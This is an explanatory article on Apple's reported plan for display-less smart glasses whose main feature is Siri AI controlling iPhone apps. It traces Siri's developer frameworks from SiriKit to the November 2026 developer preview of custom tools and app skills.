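# Apple's plan for smart glasses that control iPhone apps through Siri AI

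## Siri and iPhone apps before November 2026

On November 15, 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that the main feature of Apple's first smart glasses would be control of the wearer's iPhone apps through Siri AI, the company's rebuilt voice assistant. Apple has not announced the glasses, but it aims to show them in June 2027 and sell them before the end of that year, according to *Apple's first smart glasses will reportedly put Siri and iPhone apps front* (Keverenge, 2026), a summary of Gurman's report.

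Smart glasses are glasses with a small computer in the frame. Some models show text or images on the lens, but Apple's would not, according to Gurman. Cameras would capture the surroundings, and the wearer would speak to the glasses and listen to the reply. *Apple is building smart glasses without a display*, an article in The Decoder, relayed an earlier report by Gurman that the device is code-named N50 internally and that its cameras are meant to supply Siri with visual information.

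Apps from companies other than Apple would run on the wearer's iPhone, which would be paired with the glasses. In a post that Inquisitr reproduced in *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026), Gurman gave the examples of booking an Uber, reserving a table and ordering a coffee, "with apps running on paired iPhone". With no screen to tap, the wearer would have to use those apps through Siri. Siri has been able to work with other companies' apps for ten years, but only with some of them and only for some tasks.

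A voice assistant is software that responds to spoken requests, and carrying out an action takes much more than answering a question. If someone asks when a restaurant closes, the assistant only has to find the time and read it out. If someone asks for a table for two at seven, it has to pick the right app, pass on the time and the number of people in a form the app can use, and check whether the booking went through. A mistake in the booking can cost money. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, so they can interpret a request in almost any wording. But on an iPhone, the assistant can act in an app only if the app's developer has provided a way to do so, in a form that Apple specifies.

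### SiriKit and its fixed list

Apple first offered outside developers such a form in 2016 with SiriKit, part of that year's iPhone software, iOS 10. SiriKit sorted requests into intents and domains. Smashing Magazine's *Will SiriKit’s Intents Fit Your App?* (2018) defines an intent as a type of request with a list of parameters, and a domain as a group of related intents. For example, sending a text is an intent that requires a contact and a message, and it belongs to the messaging domain, as does reading a text.

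MacStories described a division of labor in which Siri handled the language and developers looked after their own apps. When Apple's presenters asked Siri to send a message through WeChat, Siri had to recognize a messaging request, identify the recipient and the text, and pass both to WeChat. WeChat's programmers did not have to anticipate the many ways a person might phrase the request. However, this worked only for types of requests that Apple had anticipated.

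At launch, SiriKit supported very few kinds of request. MacRumors' *Third-Party Siri Support in iOS 10 'Long-Overdue' and 'Useful in Everyday Life'* (2016) lists ride booking, messaging, photo search, payments, internet calling and workouts. Music was missing, and PCWorld pointed out at the time that people could not ask Siri to play something from Spotify or Pandora. The request "play this album on Spotify" is clear, and Spotify's app could play the album. But SiriKit had no intent for playing music, so Siri had no slot for the album's title and no way to pass it to the app. Spotify could not add an intent of its own.

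Apple had deliberately kept the list short. MacRumors cited privacy, control over Siri's behavior, and the need to develop Siri's grasp of language and context. An app received only the data it needed for each request.

The list of domains grew over the years. Packt, a publisher of programming books, lists twelve, including media and restaurant reservations. Two of the three errands in Gurman's post, booking a ride and reserving a table, therefore fit Apple's domains well before Siri AI, but ordering coffee did not. For apps with no matching domain, Apple added custom Siri Shortcuts, which tie an action to a spoken phrase. A coffee chain could offer "my usual order" this way, but the customer had to remember the phrase, and using it was more like pressing a button than having a conversation.

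App Intents, a framework Apple introduced after SiriKit, lets developers define their own intents instead of filling in ones written by Apple. In App Intents, an Intent is one action that an app offers to the system, such as booking a table, and an Entity is one item of the app's content that the system can refer to, such as a restaurant or an order. According to Apple's *App Intents* documentation from before Siri AI, these actions appear in Spotlight (the iPhone's search), in widgets, on the Action button, and in the Shortcuts app, where users chain actions together. For the more advanced abilities it was planning for Siri, however, Apple asked developers to make their actions conform to Schemas. A Schema is Apple's ready-made description of a common kind of action or content, so these abilities were still limited to the kinds Apple had described.

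### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

In June 2024, at its developer conference, WWDC, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, its name for AI features across its devices. The central feature was an improved Siri, which was to draw on the user's messages, mail and other content. It was also to have "more control over your apps", according to the event coverage in techyes' *Apple wwdc 2024 news rumors announcements ios 18 ai*. Apple then built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around this assistant, according to The Keyword (2026).

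The features that reached users were more modest. MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Apple Intelligence* describes a Siri that could carry context from one question to the next. Someone who had asked about the temperature in Raleigh could follow up with "what's the humidity?" and get the figure for Raleigh. Siri could also follow a speaker who stumbled or changed course mid-sentence. In April 2025, Apple was using its Apple Intelligence page to promote notification summaries, transcripts of recordings and a filter for interruptions, which help users read and sort information but do not make bookings.

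In March 2025 Apple confirmed that the personal features would be delayed, and a team under the executive Mike Rockwell rebuilt the underlying software around large language models, according to The Keyword. Fast Company Middle East's *Apple pitches its new phones, watches, and AirPods as vehicles for AI* attributes the delay to "developmental roadblocks and performance issues", which fits with a rebuild on that scale. iPhone 16 buyers brought a class action over the missing features, and Apple settled it for $250 million.

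Apple has already sold one product partly by promoting Siri features it had not finished, and according to Gurman, the glasses would depend on Siri much more than a phone does.

### Siri AI, announced in June and released in September

On June 8, 2026, two years after the first promise, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI as "an entirely new version of Siri". Much of the announcement repeated the 2024 plan. Personal context lets the assistant search the user's own material. Apple's examples include finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Onscreen awareness lets it take account of what the phone is showing, so a user who gets a text about a potluck can discuss with Siri what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can also look things up on the web. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between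 devices, so a user can begin on a Mac and continue on an iPhone.

In a companion release on the same day, Apple (2026) described the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Gemini is Google's family of large language models. According to Axios' *Apple debuts software updates amid Siri overhaul* (2026), Apple turned to the deal with Google after struggling to deliver by itself. Press accounts differ on how much Siri relies on Gemini. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) describes Siri as running on "a custom Google Gemini model", while Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini in training the models behind Siri AI. Engadget's version seems closer to Apple's wording, though that wording is vague enough to allow other readings.

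Some of the models run on the device, and others run on servers under a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system does not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. A component Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the models to the phone, using the Spotlight index of the user's content and the actions that apps have made available.

Apple (2026) released Siri AI in English on September 14 as part of iOS 27, with a beta label. It planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, and posted a notice of additional languages on October 26. Tom Mainelli, an analyst at the research firm IDC quoted by Fast Company Middle East, noticed at the September product event that the beta label would stay on after release, and thought going slowly might prove the right decision. Reviewers have since tested how well the assistant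 performs.

Apple's launch text, which MacDailyNews reprinted in *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), includes an example of the intended behavior. A user asks what a relative suggested doing during a coming visit. Siri searches the messages and finds that the relative wanted to bake a family recipe, pulls up the instructions from an old email, and adds the ingredients to a grocery list in Reminders. Completing several steps in one conversation is an advance on answering a question about the humidity in Raleigh, but the example involves only messages, mail and one of Apple's own apps.

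Apple named few third-party apps. Siri AI could text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, the kinds of request that SiriKit's messaging and media domains already covered. Apple said it would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, find a homework assignment in the note-taking app Notability and add a restaurant to the travel planner Tripsy. None of these examples involved booking a ride, reserving a table or ordering coffee.

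Two limits that Apple announced in June would also apply to any accessory that relies on the phone for Siri AI. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, which excludes the ordinary iPhone 15. Apple also said that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. If these regional limits were still in force in 2027, glasses that depend on Siri AI on a paired iPhone would lack their main feature in both places.

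Apple already sells something close to the reported arrangement. Its wireless earphones, AirPods, have no screen and rely on a nearby phone, and they let wearers talk to Siri AI while the iPhone stays in a pocket. Fast Company Middle East reports that wearers can also answer Siri by nodding or shaking their heads. Controlling the iPhone's apps is harder, because it depends on what those apps will let Siri do.

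### Why apps still had to fit Apple's schemas

Siri AI also reached apps through App Intents. Apple (2026) told developers in June that updates to the framework would connect their apps to personal context, app actions and onscreen awareness. Apple's developer guide describes the framework's schemas as structures that Siri already understands from years of language model training. A developer who adopts one does not have to define phrases, the main nuisance of Siri Shortcuts, or change the app's code when Siri's language abilities improve. Schemas for Entities put an app's content into the Spotlight index, where Siri can find it, and schemas for Intents let people act on that content. The guide lists task management, photo editing and communication as categories that the schemas cover.

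Developers whose apps did things the schemas didn't cover were unhappy. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread zulfishah started on Apple's developer forum, one developer discussed Apple's sample hiking app, whose Entities are trails. No schema described a trail. The developer understood this to mean that a hiker could not ask Siri to compare two trails or choose between them, and that the app's maker could do nothing about it. Spotify had been in the same position in 2016.

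A later post in the thread reports that Apple's engineers stressed in a question session that Siri can find content that fits no schema but can take only actions that fit one. Apple's (2026) summary of another session at the conference is less strict. In that session, engineers advised developers to adopt whatever parts fitted, even imperfectly, and said that an app that labeled what was on screen could let users ask about its content or act on it where no Intent matched. The two accounts do not quite agree, and developers also complained that the documentation was ambiguous. One person in the forum thread was willing to build a second AI agent into an app and have Siri send it text messages, so that every request would count as messaging. Nobody in the thread had tested this workaround, but the fact that someone considered it suggests that Siri had no direct way to pass on some requests.

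In the same session, someone asked Apple's engineers why they used hard-coded schemas instead of letting apps describe their abilities in written instructions, as developers do for other companies' assistants. They answered that fixed schemas keep Siri's behavior consistent, predictable and safe across apps, and protect privacy. Apple had made nearly the same argument for SiriKit's short list ten years earlier. On November 3, less than five months after the session, Apple began letting developers test custom actions and written app skills, much like what the questioner had described.

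## The November 3 developer preview and how Siri AI operates an app

The custom actions and app skills arrived in the first test versions of iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone software that Apple had released in September. These versions opened the Developer preview. *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reported the same day that developers could start connecting their apps to Siri AI. Before then, Siri could run a custom Intent (one that matched none of Apple's Schemas) only when the user spoke a set phrase that included the app's name.

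*Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement, in which Apple promised that people could ask "in their own words" and Siri AI would carry out any custom action a developer had built. Apple's examples were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. The last two cover booking a table and ordering coffee, two of the three errands in Gurman's post. Siri AI could also now surface any Entity in the Spotlight semantic index, even without a Schema to describe it. For example, the developer of a hiking app had no Schema for trails in June, but could now add trails to the index and offer actions on them.

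Jordan Morgan makes Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches, and Apple has no Schema for basketball. In *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, Morgan (2026) compares requests before and after the change. Before, a coach could say a set phrase to add a player, and Siri would then ask for the team, name, position and jersey number. With the new system, the coach could say in one request that Maya is joining the Tigers as a point guard with number 12, and ask to see the team afterwards. Siri AI would find the Tigers, add Maya with those details and open the team. Morgan was describing how the system should work, and had not yet marked the app's actions for Siri AI.

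Apple kept its Schemas. *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that in an online session that week, Apple's engineers said Schemas were still the best way to get Siri to respond, because Apple had already made sure they work. A messaging app therefore has little reason to write its own description of sending a text, and the preview matters most to apps that do things Apple hasn't described.

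### The actions and content an app can offer

Siri AI operates an app by choosing an Intent, filling in its parameters and handing over to code that the developer wrote, rather than by pressing the app's buttons. For a restaurant booking, the parameters might be the restaurant, the time and the number of people. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* shows the parameters going into the developer's perform method, which does the work and returns a result. When a developer builds the app, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a working app) generates information about the app's Intents and Entities for Siri and the rest of the system, according to Apple's overview of the framework. Siri AI can therefore look up what an app offers before the app is running.

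An app's existing Intents do not become available to Siri AI automatically. The developer has to mark each one with a small addition to the code, and Apple calls a marked Intent a tool. Apple's engineers explained why developers must mark Intents individually in a question session on November 5, according to Gubarenko's (2026) notes, *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*. Choosing an action from free speech is a different task from matching a set phrase. If Apple had exposed every old Intent at once, obvious requests might have worked while unusual wordings failed. Marking Intents one by one gives developers a reason to test them first.

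An app can offer Siri AI at most 40 tools, according to both Gubarenko's and Voorhees's reports of the engineers' session. The limit applies to Intents that the developer has marked for Siri AI, so an app could have more than 40 Intents in Shortcuts. When a developer asked whether Siri gets worse at choosing as the number of Intents grows, the engineers advised offering only as many tools as people need for meaningful actions and keeping each one narrow, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart.

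Voorhees compares the tools to MCP, a standard that lets AI systems such as Claude Code call outside software. In both cases, a language model reads descriptions of the available actions and picks one. The wording of those descriptions therefore affects whether Siri AI picks the right action, whereas it mattered little when users had to recite a phrase.

Actions usually need something to act on. Apple's June 2026 developer conference talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* explains that an Entity describes what a thing is, how to identify it and which of its properties matter. In a calendar app, each event is an Entity with properties such as its title and date. When a user refers to an event, Siri has to work out which Entity they mean.

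One way is to search the semantic index, which matches by meaning as well as by exact words. In Apple's sample messaging app, a user can ask for the messages with a contact named Flare about movies, and Siri can find messages that mention film titles. The developer chooses which properties go into the index and has to add new items and delete old ones. Indexing may not suit an app whose catalog is too large, sits on a company's server or changes too often. For such cases, Apple lets Siri pass the user's words to the app, which runs its own search and returns the matches. This gives the developer full control over the search, but Siri no longer helps match by meaning.

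Siri can also use what is on the screen to help identify an Entity. By default, it can read only the visible text. In a talk on advanced features at the same conference, Apple gave the example of an album page where Siri could read the track titles but could not play a track, and might be unable to answer a question about an artist whose name was not visible. If the developer attaches an Entity to each row, the user can say "play the third one" and Siri can identify the song.

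On glasses without a display, the wearer would have no list to point to, and the phone would often be in a pocket. But Siri can also get context without a screen, because developers can attach Entities to notifications, alarms and whatever is playing. When AirPods read out a message, the wearer can tell Siri to reply without naming the sender or the app. The same mechanism would suit glasses, though Apple has said nothing about using it there.

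Some requests involve two apps. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's example from the preview's documentation, in which a user asks Siri to send "my favorite sneakers" to a partner through a messaging app. Siri finds the shoes the user saved in a shopping app, identifies the partner in Contacts and passes the information to the messaging app. For this to work, the shopping app has to convert its content into a form that other apps can accept. Its developer writes that conversion once and does not need to know which app will receive the result.

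### App skills and the planner

Developers can write an app skill to tell Siri AI how an app's actions fit together, which the descriptions of individual actions don't cover. An app skill is a text file in Markdown, a simple format that marks headings and lists with ordinary characters. It begins with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions, and goes in a folder in the app called a skills bundle. Apple adopted a published format for these files that coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code also use.

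Morgan's sample skill helps coaches search their saved plays and drills. Under its instructions, Siri should start from the coach's goal, because a coach may describe a basketball concept instead of naming an item. Siri should also add to existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them, and distinguish a reusable drill from its use in one practice so that feedback ends up in the right place. Viticci quotes Apple's advice to specify which Intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar items apart and what to avoid.

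The part of Siri AI that works out the steps is named the "agentic planner" in the iOS code. Viticci found four new entries for skills in the code of the first iOS 27.3 beta. available_skills lists the names and descriptions of the skills Siri can choose from, but not their full text. view_skill loads one skill's instructions, and activated_skill_instructions holds them for the current turn of the conversation. get_skill_response lets the system receive the skill's result or a follow-up question.

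Morgan also says that Siri reads a skill's instructions only after deciding from its description that the skill applies. This presumably saves processing, since a phone may have dozens of apps with several skills each, and a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Once the instructions are loaded, the planner calls the app's tools and uses the result of one call to prepare the next. It can make up to 32 calls within a skill, according to Gubarenko's notes. Archiving 50 files one call at a time would exceed that limit, so Apple's engineers recommend tools that accept a group of items in one call. Siri AI can also combine tools without a skill. The engineers described skills as a way to add knowledge of a subject or a flexible sequence of steps, and warned against using them to make up for badly designed tools.

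An app skill is guidance, and Siri AI may not follow it exactly. The engineers said that a skill does not guarantee the order of the steps or stop Siri from calling a tool directly. If three steps must always happen in the same order, they recommend putting all three into one tool, where ordinary code runs them the same way every time. For example, an app that must check a price before charging a card should not rely on a skill's text file to enforce that order.

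Apple wrote three skills for the first beta. One gives Siri instructions for selecting and editing text in the Notes app. Viticci also found that Apple's skills for managing files describe the new tools by comparing them to bash commands, which programmers type to copy, move and search for files. The underlying model was probably trained on many such commands, so the comparison would help it use tools that weren't in its training data.

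Siri AI sends information about the tools and their parameters to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which help choose the tool, and custom tools do not work offline in the preview. The chosen action then runs in the app on the phone, often in an extension, a small separate part that the system can start without opening the whole app. The engineers said extensions generally start faster, but promised no particular speed. If Apple keeps this design, glasses that work through a paired iPhone would need the phone to be online for any custom action, even one the app could carry out offline.

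### An example: "book a table for two at seven"

The following example uses a hypothetical restaurant-booking app and is based on Apple's documentation and its engineers' answers. A user says, "Book a table for two at seven."

The developer must first declare an Intent for booking and mark it as a tool. Its parameters would be the restaurant, date and time, and number of people, each with a title and a short description. Another parameter could hold free text, such as a request for a table by the window. The developer would also declare two kinds of Entity, restaurants and reservations. The user's favorite restaurants could go into the semantic index. The full list would probably stay on the company's server, so for other restaurants Siri would pass the name to the app, which would search for it. The developer would also need a perform method that contacts the server and makes the booking.

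#### Choosing the app

For actions that fit a Schema, Siri can use a person's habits to choose an app when the request doesn't name one. Apple's talk describes someone who often messages a friend in one particular app. The app reports each message to the system in what Apple calls a donation. Eventually, Siri may infer which app to use when the person asks to message that friend.

Siri AI, by contrast, considers an app's custom tools only when something in the context makes them available, according to Gubarenko's notes. The engineers gave examples in which the user names the app, has it on screen, has an active Live Activity from it (a display that follows something in progress, such as a ride), or has just received one of its Entities in a search. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) adds the case where the app is already part of the conversation.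 The engineers did not mention a setting that lets users choose a default app for custom tools.

Apple lists booking a reservation among its examples of custom actions, so these conditions probably apply to the booking app in this example. If the user says only "book a table for two at seven" while looking at the Home Screen, Siri AI may have no booking tool to call. Adding the app's name would fix this. The user could also first ask Siri to find the Italian restaurant they saved last month. If Siri finds it among the booking app's Entities, the app's tools become available, and "book a table there for two at seven" can then work without naming the app.

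Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, whom Tsai quotes, writes that users will not have to name the app in many cases. His example is a request to change the address of a ride while the ride app has a Live Activity running. Someone ordering a new ride would have no such activity, and would usually have to name the company. This would be a small burden for someone wearing glasses, but a person who knew which service they preferred would not need to be told.

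#### Filling in the details

"Two" is the number of people and "seven" is the time. Siri AI can take several values from one sentence, and the parameter descriptions help it work out what each value means. If the time is described as a mealtime, "seven" more likely means this evening than tomorrow morning. When several details belong together, the developer can also define a temporary Entity that Siri fills in as a unit. Apple's engineers gave a flight search as an example.

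Siri would have to ask which restaurant the user wants unless an earlier request or the screen supplies it. If the user answers "Rosa's" and the app knows two restaurants with that name, Siri can offer a choice, as it does with contacts who have similar names. The app's own code can also ask questions once it is running. In Apple's sample music app, the code asks the user to name a new timer only if another timer is already going. The booking app could ask about indoor or outdoor seating only if the restaurant has both. Apple advises developers to ask such questions sparingly. A phone user can tap an answer in a second, but on glasses each question would mean another round of listening and speaking.

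#### Asking for confirmation

When Siri has all the details, it may ask the user to confirm before it runs the Intent. Apple says this protects against unintended side effects, which it calls a known risk with large language models. Confirmation matters most for actions that change a person's data or affect the outside world. For example, Siri can ask for confirmation on its own when someone cancels a trip in a calendar. It may change a private event without asking, but ask before changing a lunch that other people are attending.

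By default, Siri assumes that an Entity is private and may act without asking the user to confirm. Developers can declare that an item is shared or public, which Siri considers when deciding whether to ask. A reservation affects a restaurant and perhaps a second guest, so it seems clear that Siri should ask before making one. However, Apple says only that Siri "can" or "may" confirm, so a careful developer would not rely on Siri to do so.

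The developer can instead make the app ask for confirmation. Apple's *App Intents updates* includes an option to do this only under certain conditions. The booking app could use it when a restaurant charges a deposit, and Siri would state the restaurant, time, number of guests and deposit before the app took any money. The list also includes a way to make an action reversible, which here would mean canceling the reservation.

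Apple's Schemas help developers find missing actions, which a custom Intent does not. In Apple's talk, an engineer adopts the Schema for sending a message and tries to build the app. The build fails in Xcode, Apple's programming software, because the app has no matching action for drafting a message, which Siri may need when it asks for confirmation. Xcode then generates an outline of the missing action. Judging by its examples, Apple has written no such set of related actions for restaurant bookings, so developers have to work out the missing parts themselves.

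Apple published all this guidance on confirmation before it opened Siri AI to custom tools. The confirmation step may work the same way in the preview, but developers would have to check.

#### Returning the result

The app contacts the server and makes the booking. If the server is slow, the app can request extra background time from the system and report progress. The app then returns the new reservation as an Entity, along with a reply for Siri to give.

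Apple lets developers write that reply in two versions. Siri can show the shorter one next to something on the screen, so "Booked" would be enough beside a card with the restaurant's name and the time. Siri reads the full version aloud on voice-only devices such as AirPods, so it has to make sense on its own, as in "Your table for two at Rosa's is booked for seven this evening." Glasses without a display would presumably need the full version too, and developers who write it for AirPods would already have it.

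If no table is free at 7:00, the app can return a description of the problem or ask the user to choose between 6:30 and 8:00. An app skill could include an instruction for Siri AI to check for free tables before it tries to book. Since Siri AI may not follow a skill exactly, the booking tool should also make this check.

Returning the reservation as an Entity helps with the next request. If the user says "send that to Sam", Siri AI can pass the details to a messaging app if the booking app has made them available in a form that app accepts.

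### Who can use the preview, and when customers will

The preview works in the 27.3 developer betas of iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, the operating system for Apple's headset. According to Radar Digital, it needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence and is set to one of the six supported languages. Apple's engineers said app skills and tools work the same way on every supported iPhone.

They also recommended testing in two stages. Developers should first check, without involving Siri, that each Intent runs, finds the right Entities and returns the right result. This part behaves the same way every time, so ordinary software tests are enough. Developers should then use Siri Evaluations, a new testing tool that runs scenarios and checks which tools and skills Siri AI chooses. A booking app might pass every test in the first stage and still fail in the second because Siri picks the search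 tool instead of the booking tool.

Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can only test their integrations internally for now, and that App Store submissions will open in spring. Radar Digital gives the date as spring 2027 in the Northern Hemisphere. That would be shortly before June 2027, when Apple aims to show the glasses, according to Gurman.

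iOS 27.3 itself should come out earlier. Voorhees expects it in January, judging by past years, and says that it will let developers change how information from their apps looks in Siri's replies. Tools and app skills from other companies will follow in the spring. An iPhone owner who installs iOS 27.3 on the first day should therefore not expect to book a table through a custom action.

The update was still in testing on November 16, when gen-ai.news' *Apple is testing daily usage limits for more complex Siri AI interactions* (2026) described new code in the developer betas. The code sets a daily limit per device on certain demanding features, including multi-step requests that draw on personal context. Simple requests, such as setting a timer or sending a message, would remain unlimited. At the November 5 session, Apple's engineers could not say whether usage limits would apply to the developer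 or the user. No report of a public release had appeared by December 6, 2026.

Apple's own apps are further along than those of other companies. Apple said on November 3 that it had started rolling out the new abilities in fifteen named apps, including Calendar, Mail, Maps, Notes, Photos and Safari. It said people would be able to find a coffee shop they visited last week, or archive files they had not opened in over a year. Snell (2026) reports in *Siri AI keeps on improving* that the 27.3 betas added major Siri AI features to Safari. The Notes skill also appeared in those betas, so most iPhone owners will have to wait for the finished update to use either.

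## What Bloomberg reported on November 15

Twelve days after Apple opened the Developer preview, Gurman connected it to the planned glasses in Power On, his Bloomberg newsletter. The details below come from his posts on X and other outlets' summaries of the newsletter.

### The project before November

Apple began working on the glasses in the early 2020s, according to Inquisitr. Its first computer for the face was the $3,499 Vision Pro headset. Keverenge writes that Apple struggled to persuade consumers to wear one, while Meta succeeded with a much simpler device that barely looks like technology.

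Gurman's early reports on the glasses described much of the present design. iDownloadBlog's *Apple smart glasses coming in 2026 rumored to be comparable to Meta’s* quotes a description of glasses with cameras, microphones and speakers that take requests through Siri. Tom's Guide's *Apple smart glasses* says the project was still at an early stage in spring 2025. That May, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers* that Apple's chip designers were working on a processor for the glasses.

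In February 2026 Gurman grouped the glasses with a pendant and AirPods with cameras. All three would connect to the iPhone and let Siri act on what the cameras see, according to The Verge's *Apple is reportedly planning to launch AI-powered glasses, a pendant, and AirPods*. Stuff's *Apple smart glasses sounding ready to go head-to-head with Meta* pointed out that none would have a screen. By April Gurman was using the code name N50 for the glasses, and eWeek's *Apple’s AI Smart Glasses Could Launch Sooner Than You Think* (2026) described them as a direct competitor to Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

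The schedule then slipped. Shortly before Apple's June conference, ChannelNews' *Apple Smart Glasses Pushed To Late 2027 As Siri Delays Bite* (2026) linked the delay to the new Siri, which was reportedly also holding up other Apple products. In July, Chen (2026) gave a second explanation in *Apple’s smart glasses delay reportedly stems in part from major privacy concerns*, reporting that the team was exploring several privacy-related changes. On the same day, iClarified's *Apple Smart Glasses Now Targeted for WWDC 2027 Reveal* (2026) gave June 2027 as the new unveiling date and listed some of the intended privacy protections, including on-device AI and no facial recognition. The two explanations are compatible because Chen presents privacy as only part of the reason.

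### Siri AI as the main feature

Gurman's central claim is that the glasses "will offer Siri AI app integrations as its flagship feature". In his February report, the prominent feature was Siri's use of the cameras. Apple would now promote the glasses mainly for tasks a wearer can finish without taking out a phone.

In his post on X, Gurman named only one company, Uber. Keverenge's summary of the newsletter adds coffee from Starbucks, restaurant reservations through OpenTable, and movie tickets. Apple has these uses in mind, but neither Keverenge nor Inquisitr reports that Uber, Starbucks or OpenTable has agreed to anything. Uber may well be working with Apple, but Gurman's mention of it is not evidence of that. Each use would depend on the app's developer adding support, according to 男子ハック's *Apple、スマートグラスにSiri AIでiPhoneアプリ連携。2027年6月発表を目指す* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site.

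According to Gurman, developers would add Siri controls to their existing iPhone apps instead of writing separate apps for the glasses. Inquisitr, citing MacRumors, reports that those apps would run on the paired iPhone because the glasses have limited processing power and memory. The arrangement would also save developers work. A coffee chain that prepares its app for Siri AI on the phone would already have done most of what the glasses need, though it would still want to check that an order makes sense to someone who can only hear it.

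Apple currently plans to require a fairly recent iPhone for the glasses and not to support Android. The summaries do not include the oldest compatible model. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so the main feature could hardly work with older iPhones unless Apple relaxed that rule. Apple could also require a newer model for the glasses.

Gurman wrote that Apple released the Developer preview partly to encourage developers to get their iPhone apps ready for the glasses now. The preview is also useful without glasses, because people with an iPhone or AirPods want to book tables by voice too. Apple had promised better control of apps in June 2024, long before it had any glasses to sell. Its public examples for the preview closely match the errands in Gurman's post, but they would match just as well if Apple had only the phone in mind.

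Gurman also reported that Apple would introduce support for its own apps in December 2026 and for other companies' apps in 2027. 男子ハック connects the December date with the finished version of iOS 27.3, which Voorhees expects in January. This gap of a few weeks hardly matters for the glasses, since both dates fall well before the planned launch. The later date for other companies' apps matters more, because ordering a coffee or a ride depends on those apps.

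Apple regards its existing apps as a major advantage over rival glasses, according to the MacRumors account that Inquisitr cites. It also wants Siri AI to connect a group of new devices, including the glasses, the AirPods with cameras and the HomeView smart home product, much as iCloud connected its devices in the early 2010s. *苹果智能眼镜细节曝光，居然是戴在脸上的 AirPods* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, adds that Apple could earn money from purchases made through Siri. The article mixes Gurman's reporting with its writer's opinions, and this remark reads like one of the opinions.

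### From the frames to the phone and back

Suppose Starbucks has prepared its app for Siri AI, and someone wearing the glasses, with an iPhone in their pocket, says "Order my usual latte from Starbucks." Gurman has reported some of the steps that would follow, and others are inferences from how Siri AI works on the phone today.

The microphones in the frames pick up the spoken request, and the glasses send it to the phone. This is consistent with *Apple's Smart Glasses to Control iPhone Apps Through Siri AI*, in which Levytam (2026) describes Siri as handling requests from the frames through existing iPhone apps. Levytam doesn't specify which device turns the speech into text. The phone seems more likely to do most of that work because it has far more computing power. The two devices could connect over Bluetooth, as AirPods do with an iPhone, but that is also an inference.

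Siri AI then has to choose an action in the Starbucks app. If Apple keeps the preview's design, its servers help with the choice, so the phone has to be online. The app's own code then runs on the phone. This is the best-supported step, because Gurman wrote in his own post that the apps would run there.

The app may need to know which branch should make the coffee. A phone could show a map, but with the glasses Siri would ask through the speakers in the frames, and the wearer would answer aloud. A similar exchange could confirm the price. It is less clear how the wearer would approve the payment. iPhone owners often use their face or a passcode, which is awkward when the phone is in a pocket, and neither Inquisitr nor Keverenge describes an alternative. Apple might accept a spoken yes for small amounts, or a nod, which AirPods wearers can already use to answer Siri.

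Once Starbucks accepts the order, the phone sends Siri's spoken reply to the glasses, and the wearer hears when the latte will be ready.

The cameras could shorten some requests. A person standing outside a restaurant might say "Book a table here for seven," and Siri would identify the restaurant from the image. The Verge's summary of Gurman's February report mentions using "visual context to carry out actions". To make the booking, Siri would also have to match the restaurant's sign to the right Entity in the app, such as the correct branch of a chain. Apple has a method for linking what is on a phone's screen to Entities, and it may be planning something similar for camera images, but the November summaries do not describe one.

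#### When the phone is not close by

The glasses would have Wi-Fi, and some functions would continue when the iPhone is not nearby. 爱范儿 gives playing audio as an example. Inquisitr, citing The Verge, says a wearer could theoretically walk away from the phone and keep listening over Wi-Fi, although the glasses would not be a fully independent device.

This exception does not cover other companies' apps. A wearer who left the phone at home could perhaps listen to music in a café with Wi-Fi, but could not order coffee through Siri. It is also uncertain how much of Siri would work without the phone. Answering a general question requires only a connection to a server, so Apple could in principle offer that over Wi-Fi. Searching the wearer's messages is harder if their index is stored on the phone.

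### Hardware and other uses

The prototypes are slightly thinner than Meta's second-generation Ray-Ban glasses, according to *Apple's Smart Glasses Strategy Hinges on Siri and iPhone Apps* (Charlton, 2026). Some test units have oval camera openings flush with the frame. Apple is developing several styles and colors, and Inquisitr reports that the company is paying particular attention to materials, sensors and sound.

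The glasses run a reduced version of visionOS 28, the next generation of the Vision Pro's software. The current version is 27, and Apple normally presents the next one at its June conference, so this detail fits a June 2027 unveiling. Apple derived the processor from older Apple Watch chip designs. Like a watch, glasses have to run for a long time on a small battery. 爱范儿 also mentions Apple-designed wireless components and a separate vision engine that processes live camera images. This engine could let the glasses do some visual work themselves, which would suit the on-device AI that iClarified described in July, but a request such as the coffee order might still involve Apple's servers.

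To charge the glasses, testers attach a flat magnetic connector with three pins, about as big as a Tic Tac, to the left arm close to its tip. They can wear the glasses while charging them, which *Apple Smart Glasses Prototypes Reportedly Run visionOS 28* (Levytam, 2026) also notes. Gurman said it was unclear whether the retail version would use the same connector.

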